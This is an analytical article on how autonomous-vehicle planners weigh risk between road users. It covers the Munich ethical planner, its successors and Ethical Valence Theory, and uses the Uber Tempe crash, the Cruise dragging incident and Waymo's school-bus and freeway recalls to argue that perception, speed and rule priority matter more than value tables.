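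Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everybody compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to risks similar to those under the selfish planner, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower risks. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

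These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ethical planner was built to lower the same risk scores that the researchers used to judge it. The simulated accidents, a more independent test, broadly showed the same pattern, but total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the benefit to these vulnerable road users remains unconfirmed.

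According to TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), the planner picks from thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. The published research code is far slower. According to the instructions in the planner's open repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running the 2,000 scenarios on ten parallel threads takes about 48 hours, or about 14 minutes per scenario on each thread. The code also logs every run, so a version for a vehicle would be faster. In February 2023 TUM planned to test the software in traffic with its research vehicle, EDGAR, but the results published with the planner come only from simulation.

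### What risk repairs and what it leaves open

The planner fixes three faults of the per-entity value model. It handles uncertain outcomes, it considers how risk is distributed as well as how much there is, and it doesn't rank people by who they are. But it also doesn't count people properly, because it gives each vehicle a single risk value, so a full bus counts as much as a car with only a driver.

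The responsibility term also gives the planner some social context. The software calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules, and treats people who are outside it at the time of a collision as partly responsible. Motorised road users always get a small amount of responsibility because their mass and speed make traffic more dangerous. But the researchers concede that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. It also has no information about age, so it can't excuse children who cross on red, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine site did excuse them.

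Like a value table, the algorithm does not account for intention. It gives harm used as a means the same weight as an equally likely and equally severe side effect.

Errors in the harm estimate lead to worse decisions. In the overtaking example, suppose the estimate for the cyclist were 0.3 when the true figure is 0.6. The first two terms would then add up to 0.0030 for the path near the cyclist, and all three terms would favour that path. Every vehicle with the same software would make the same mistake. The harm scale also stops at serious injury, so it doesn't distinguish a badly broken leg from a death.

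Someone has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to reach a social consensus about them, but also suggest that cultures and even individuals might want different settings. Those two ideas conflict. As the researchers note, passengers have an incentive to choose vehicles that protect them whatever the harm to others, so letting owners set the weights could bring back the selfish planner. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to make such decisions, whether it likes it or not.

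Kirchmair and Paulo had already responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues sum up the debate about the planner as a complaint that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. The conflict isn't a serious objection by itself, since the weights exist to settle it. The objection about context is stronger. The worst-off term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, where it takes priority over raising the average. In the Munich formula it is one term among several, and a low enough weight or a high enough γ makes it irrelevant.

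### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, built the Munich harm formula and three of the four principles, all but responsibility, into a system called EthicAR. EthicAR uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator. It earns rewards for making progress and driving smoothly, but has to keep its ethical cost below a limit. They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, which counted only the risk to its own vehicle, and compared both with a standard agent trained without a risk cost.

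| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to own vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no limit | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish, limit 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical, limit 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish, limit 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Ethical, limit 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also protects the vehicle's own passengers. The table supports this at the stricter limit but not at the looser one. Even at the stricter limit, the selfish agent could have reduced its own risk by driving exactly as the ethical agent did. It probably didn't have to, because its cost has one component instead of three, so the same limit is easier to meet.

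Another gap in EthicAR is that it estimates the probability of a collision as zero unless the vehicle's planned path overlaps the other road user's most likely path. A path that passes ten centimetres from where a cyclist will probably be therefore counts as free of risk, even though a small wobble would cause a collision. In one test scenario, however, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the other agents tried to overtake.

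Tolksdorf and colleagues make the more basic objection that the Munich planner calculates everybody's risk from its own vehicle's information. Suppose an automated vehicle overtakes a car through the driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. Its sensors have tracked the car throughout, so the manoeuvre looks safe, but it surprises the driver. This objection is sound, but they are wrong to add that the planner ignores differences in severity between road users, since its harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

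Their own planner estimates how uncertain others are about what the vehicle will do next. It can minimise the risk from its own perspective (egoistic), from the others' perspective (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). They ran 683 scenarios at a T-junction, at a merging point and on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the vehicle in much more danger.

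When turning left at the junction, the egoistic version went ahead of an approaching car, while the collective version waited. At the merging point, the collective version took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a wider one. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, and the simulated cars didn't react to the vehicle. The percentages therefore show what the planner does if its assumptions about other drivers are correct.

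The three planners also differ in how consideration for others affects the passengers' risk. That risk stayed about the same with the Munich planner, rose with the collective planner, and fell with EthicAR at the stricter limit. Because the risk models and scenarios differed, there isn't yet a general answer.

### How people judge risky manoeuvres

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people in two studies how an automated vehicle should behave when the probabilities of the outcomes are known and when they are unknown, and how they judged its behaviour after it had harmed someone. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, participants chose whether the vehicle should brake and stay in its lane or swerve. Meder and colleagues report a preference for defaults, which here means staying in the lane.

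Expected value alone can't produce a preference for staying in lane, because it treats a 10 percent risk in the lane and a 10 percent risk after swerving as equal. A designer would need to add a context term for leaving the lane. For example, if people were indifferent between a 30 percent risk of hitting someone in the lane and a 20 percent risk of hitting someone by swerving, the term would be worth 10 percentage points. When the probabilities are unknown, expected value can't be calculated unless someone guesses them, but a default of staying in lane can still be applied. Staying in lane also makes a vehicle easier for others to predict, which is a good reason to value it beyond the outcome of one manoeuvre.

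The Munich planner's risk cost has no term for staying in lane. Its comfort cost penalises abrupt movements, but the planner drops that cost when no valid path is left, the kind of emergency in which people would want the vehicle to keep its lane.

The swerving experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi reviewed showed that people respond to probability as expected value predicts. But a survey of a representative sample in Germany found that the manoeuvres people preferred in everyday traffic differed significantly from those that would simply minimise collisions. This doesn't refute expected value, which also accounts for how bad each collision would be.

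Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* illustrates the difference with a car that can either drive in the middle of its lane to keep the number of accidents low, or move closer to a single cyclist to reduce the risk of hitting a car with four people in it. Suppose that in a million passes, it would hit the cyclist once and the other car once if it drove in the middle of the lane, but would hit the cyclist 2.5 times and the other car 0.5 times if it drove closer to the cyclist.

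| Expected number per million passes | Middle of the lane | Closer to the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2 | 3 |
| People involved in the other vehicle or on the bicycle | 5 | 4.5 |
| Serious injuries among them | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last row assumes that a collision seriously injures the cyclist 60 percent of the time and each person in the other car 10 percent of the time. Counting collisions or serious injuries favours the middle of the lane, while counting people favours moving closer to the cyclist. If an experiment showed participants only the collision risks, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who moved away from the middle was rejecting expected value or imagining different injuries.

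### Claims instead of values

Ethical Valence Theory keeps a ranking of road users but uses it differently from a per-entity value model. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on the vehicle for safety. The worse a person's likely injuries, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a valence, a weight that depends on categories such as type of road user or age. When the vehicle can't satisfy every claim, a rule called the moral profile decides between them. The researchers deny that this makes the vehicle a moral agent. In their view, people do the moral reasoning, and the machine only runs the resulting calculation.

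In normal driving, the valences affect how much distance the vehicle keeps from different road users. If it predicts that every available action will end in a collision, it switches to the chosen profile. Evans and colleagues describe three families of profiles, all based on each person's expected harm:

- A utilitarian profile minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm, each multiplied by the person's valence.
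- A contractarian profile minimises the largest expected harm while keeping the others below a danger threshold. It has to obey the traffic code and may not endanger people who had no part in the situation, so driving onto the sidewalk is always forbidden.
- An egalitarian profile multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of how unequal the harms are, so that very unequal outcomes cost more.

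The utilitarian profile is a per-entity value model with probabilities added. The other two profiles are not per-entity value models, because they don't simply sum what happens to each person. The egalitarian formula has the levelling-down problem in an extreme form. If it measures inequality between road users, an action that harms everyone severely but equally gets a penalty of zero, so it ranks above an action that slightly harms one person.

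Whom the vehicle protects depends on both the valences and the ethical profile it follows. Suppose it can continue towards a child, whose expected harm would be 0.3, or swerve into a wall, where the passenger's would be 0.5. Without valences, a vehicle with the utilitarian profile continues. If the child's valence is 2 and the passenger's is 1, the weighted harms are 0.6 and 0.5, so the vehicle swerves. Evans and colleagues also describe a risk-averse altruist profile, which protects the person with the highest valence unless the passenger would face severe harm. If 0.5 counts as severe, a vehicle with this profile continues towards the child, even with the same valences.

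This improves on a single table because one person's priority can depend on the resulting harm to someone else. Using age as a valence in an unavoidable collision would conflict with German law, but a designer could limit the valences to type of road user, which would bring the theory closer to the Munich planner. Evans and colleagues insist that valences should reflect vulnerability, fairness or liability rather than popularity. They suggest agreeing on the right answers to a set of standard cases and then finding weights that reproduce them. If those answers come from surveys of crash dilemmas, however, the weights will reproduce respondents' preferences for popular people, which the theory is supposed to exclude.

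## Driverless cars on public roads: Tempe, Cruise and Waymo

The models described so far all start from a list of who and what is in the vehicle's way. Researchers supply that list in an experiment, but on a road the software has to work it out from sensor data. Several of the best-documented failures of driverless cars in the United States began with a mistake at this stage, and others began when the software applied a rule in the wrong situation. None of the incidents below required the car to choose between two victims.

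### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running a test version of Uber's driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber gave the system's data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

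| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
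| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where the object had been. It then had only one position and no direction of movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a little longer, the software combined her latest positions with the usual goal of objects with that label. Vehicles and bicycles normally follow their lane, so with either label it predicted that she would travel alongside the car, but she was walking into its path.

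Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough to save her. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it classified the person as a pedestrian continuously, and it never classified her as one.

A rough calculation shows how much time the car lost because of these changes. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. A car braking within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. When the software first predicted a path along the left lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away. A correct prediction made as late as a little over two seconds before impact could therefore have prevented the collision without an emergency manoeuvre.

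The car hit her at 39 mph. The software had recognised the danger 1.2 seconds earlier, too late for gentle braking to prevent the collision. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, during which the software checked the hazard and the safety operator could take over. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

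The NTSB named the operator, rather than the labels, as the probable cause. She was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, among other factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, that braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

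### A value for an object without a settled label

A per-entity value model would not have helped in Tempe. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's way. A model that multiplies values by probabilities would have multiplied her value by a collision probability of about zero, giving a result of about zero whether her value was 2 or 2 million. From 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did predict a collision, but there was no second victim to compare her with, and the car needed to brake, which it could do without ranking anyone.

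A table of values can also do harm when a person's value depends on how the software labels her. In the earlier invented example, an adult has a value of 2.0. If unknown objects have a value of zero and the software looks up only the most likely label, her value drops from 2.0 to zero whenever her label changes from "pedestrian" to "other". A planner that chooses a new path several times a second could turn away from her, then back towards her, as the label changes.

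The obvious repair is to average over the possible labels:

value of the object = P(person) × value of a person + P(not a person) × value of the alternative

If the software puts the chance that the object is a person at 20 percent and the alternative is a plastic bag, the average is 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4. The car would then hit the object to spare a dog. This is the earlier problem of accepting a 5 percent risk to a person to spare a dog, except that the uncertainty is now about what the object is rather than whether the car will hit it. The average also depends on how accurately the software estimates its uncertainty, so it will be wrong if the software assigns a high probability to a bicycle when the object is a person.

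The fewer categories a table has, the less a wrong label can change the decision. A planner that gives all unprotected road users the same weight doesn't need to determine whether the woman is a pedestrian or a cyclist. It still has to distinguish her from a plastic bag and predict where she is going. Uber later addressed the failure directly by changing the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

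A pure table would also have scored a collision at 39 mph the same as one at 10 mph. Uber's software had a similar flaw, because it did not brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber changed that after the crash too.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to Cruise, its car "unavoidably struck her", then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

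Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, summarised the consulting firm Exponent's analysis of the crash. The Cruise car couldn't have predicted that the other driver would throw the woman into its lane. It detected that collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her. She then fell, and most of her body, apart from her legs, was out of view of the car's laser sensor, or lidar. The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The car then moved off at 7.7 mph to pull over to the curb, as its programming required for safety, although it could have stayed where it was.

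Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision, since a stopped car in a traffic lane endangers other people. Here it was dangerous because the software had misclassified the collision and was no longer tracking the woman's location. Nothing in these findings suggests that the software put clearing the lane above her safety.

Suppose the planner had used a value table with probabilities. If an adult is worth 2.0 and clearing the lane is worth an invented 0.01, the car should stay put when the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.01 / 2.0, or one in 200. For a child worth 2.6, the limit is about one in 260. The difference hardly matters here, because anyone who understood what had happened would have put the chance far above both limits, while the software effectively treated it as zero.

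In the model's defense, a large enough value for human life would have stopped the car if the software had allowed even a 1 percent chance that it was wrong about where the person was. That is a good argument for representing uncertainty. But a single value for everybody would have been enough, and a simple rule would be more reliable. After hitting a person, the car stays where it is until someone has established where that person is. The rule depends on uncertainty about the person's location, not on any characteristic of the victim.

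### Waymo and the school buses

By late 2025 the main operator of driverless taxis in America was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its most persistent problem has been school buses. Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the national road safety regulator, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* after a Waymo passed a bus in Atlanta.

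The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such cases by then or soon after. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that in one case the car drove on while a student was still in the road. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's count reached 20 on 1 December and that Atlanta's schools knew of six cases. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and said Waymo refused.

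Waymo explained the fault in the recall document it filed in December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep the car from impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the car predicted what others intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

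The fault involved the ranking of two rules of conduct. Staying out of a bus's way is normally considerate, but the software put this courtesy above the duty to remain stopped when the bus had stopped so that traffic would wait for it. The updated software reversed that order.

A table with a very high value for children would not have produced the right behaviour. The school bus rule protects children drivers haven't seen, such as a child about to run round the front of the bus. If the sensors detect nobody in the road, a per-entity model has no entity to value, so it gives no reason to wait. A designer can add the probability of a hidden child, but that probability has to be estimated from the flashing lights, the stop arm and the time of day. It is simpler to make the law a hard constraint, so that the car waits whether or not it has detected a child.

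Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass buses. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

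Human judgement therefore didn't make up for the software's uncertainty in this case. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, which matters when comparing Waymo with ordinary traffic. The Austin radio station Talk1370 (2026) reported that the NTSB later added a bus-passing incident on 25 March to its investigation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have fixed what the first repair did not, though a violation may not lead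 to a citation.

### Ambulances, closed roads and a child

Emergency scenes cause similar difficulties, because the people in charge often suspend the normal rules. After a deadly shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove the car away. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports Waymo's account that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The head of the local ambulance service said that responders had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the delay had affected any patient.

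In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion, according to a report based on body-camera video (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). By July, NHTSA had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and was demanding that their makers fix the problem (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

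A value table covers only the people the car might hit. A patient can also die because a stopped car is blocking an ambulance. Adding a value for the patient would favor moving the car, but the software would still have to work out which way the ambulance needs to go and what an officer's gesture means.

Closed roads are a more frequent problem. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged a recall of up to 3,871 Waymo systems in June. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026), another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)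 barred Waymo from all California freeways, and the company stopped its freeway rides in other states as well. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that such cars identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context".

The May 2026 recall for flooded roads concerned software that could detect a hazard but respond too weakly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that was possibly too deep to cross, then slow down without stopping. Only the car and its passengers were at risk, so a ranking of victims has no bearing on this fault either.

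| Problem | Official action by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Recall of 3,067 vehicles; NHTSA inquiry into whether the repair worked; NTSB investigation |
| Flooded roads | Recall of more than 3,000 vehicles |
| Freeway construction zones | Recall of up to 3,871 systems; ban from California freeways |
| Interference with first responders | NHTSA demand for a solution from the industry |
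| Collision with a child | NHTSA and NTSB investigations |

A Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings that the car was travelling at 17 mph and that the child came out between queued cars. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school.

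Once the child was in the road, the car had to brake, whatever value its software assigned to children's lives. The moral decision came earlier, in the choice of speed. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 from 10 mph. If a child steps out 6 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits the child at about 12 mph. Driving past a school with a 200-metre frontage at 10 mph instead of 17 mph adds 18 seconds to the trip.

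The software can include a value for children in that choice by weighting the risk of hitting one. But it has to apply that weight to a child it can't yet detect, based on the school nearby and the parents dropping off their children.

### Waymo's safety record

These incidents should be weighed against the total amount of driving. Waymo's cars had covered 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures reported by NPR. In November 2026 the company claimed, based on its own figures, that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. NPR mentions independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the general claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

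Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) counts 572 crashes of automated vehicles reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo. Waymo's share mostly reflects how many of the state's driverless cars belong to it, and doesn't show who caused the crashes.

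The company's record is good evidence that its cars seldom hurt people. It is much weaker evidence about how they behave around school buses and ambulances, because a car that passes a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone does not add to the crash statistics. The cars could therefore break a particular rule repeatedly and still have a low crash rate.

### Do crash dilemmas happen?

When asked about crash dilemmas, engineers who build driverless cars often reply that a well-designed car will not face one. They say the car drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, and brakes if something goes wrong. On this view, working out whom a car should hit takes time away from improving its sensors and brakes.

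The incidents above give this view some support, because spending money on a table of values would not have prevented any of the injuries. Correct prediction would have prevented the Tempe crash, and in the other incidents the remedy was to stop, wait or slow down.

A self-driving car can still face a dilemma, because it can't control what others do. In Goodall's example, a vehicle at a traffic light has made no mistake but is boxed in when a truck comes up behind it. Cruise describes its car's first impact with the woman as unavoidable. If she had landed a few metres further away and a cyclist had been in the next lane, the software might have had to choose between two people.

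Philosophers also point out that rare events add up over a fleet. Suppose a car meets a real crash dilemma once in 100 million miles, a rate invented for illustration. Waymo's 2025 fleet, driving 2 million miles a week, would meet about one a year. If automated vehicles drove all of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, they would meet about 30,000 a year, though better cars would lower the rate. NHTSA reasoned in the same way when it heard of a single Waymo passing a school bus. Given the fleet's mileage, it correctly judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

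The fleet argument shows that the software needs some policy for these cases, but not that the policy needs a value for each kind of victim. Braking hard and staying in lane is also a policy, and it requires much less information.

The stronger objection to the engineers' position is that ordinary driving already distributes risk, because this objection doesn't depend on dilemmas. One example is the choice of speed past the school in Santa Monica, and the software makes similar choices on every trip. Engineers are right that crash dilemmas deserve little of their time, but that doesn't mean their work is free of moral decisions.

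### What developers disclose

Developers disclose little about how their systems weigh one harm against another, and most of what the public knows came out after something had gone wrong. The NTSB's report on Tempe is unusually detailed. Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second pause because of false alarms, in which the software detects a danger that isn't there and brakes violently. The pause traded one harm against another, since an unnecessary emergency stop can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, while a late one can kill a pedestrian. Uber set the balance with the length of the pause and two braking limits, none of which would look like an ethical judgement to someone reading the code.

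Waymo's recall document describes only in general terms which of two aims took priority. It doesn't give the weights or state how sure the software had to be that it was impeding a bus before the car drove on. It also doesn't state how Waymo would have its cars treat different people in an unavoidable collision.

The Cruise case shows how unreliable voluntary disclosure can be. Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that the car had then dragged her, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, according to Luu's notes on the report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

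A table of values for different kinds of people is therefore a poor first request for regulators who want to know how a driverless car weighs harms, because a manufacturer could truthfully answer that it has none. The design choices that mattered in these incidents were how much uncertainty the software allowed before braking, how fast it drove near people it couldn't detect, which rule it followed when two conflicted, and what it did after a collision it hadn't correctly identified. A regulator could require manufacturers to state these choices in advance and test them in simulation, including in cases where the software's label for an object keeps changing.
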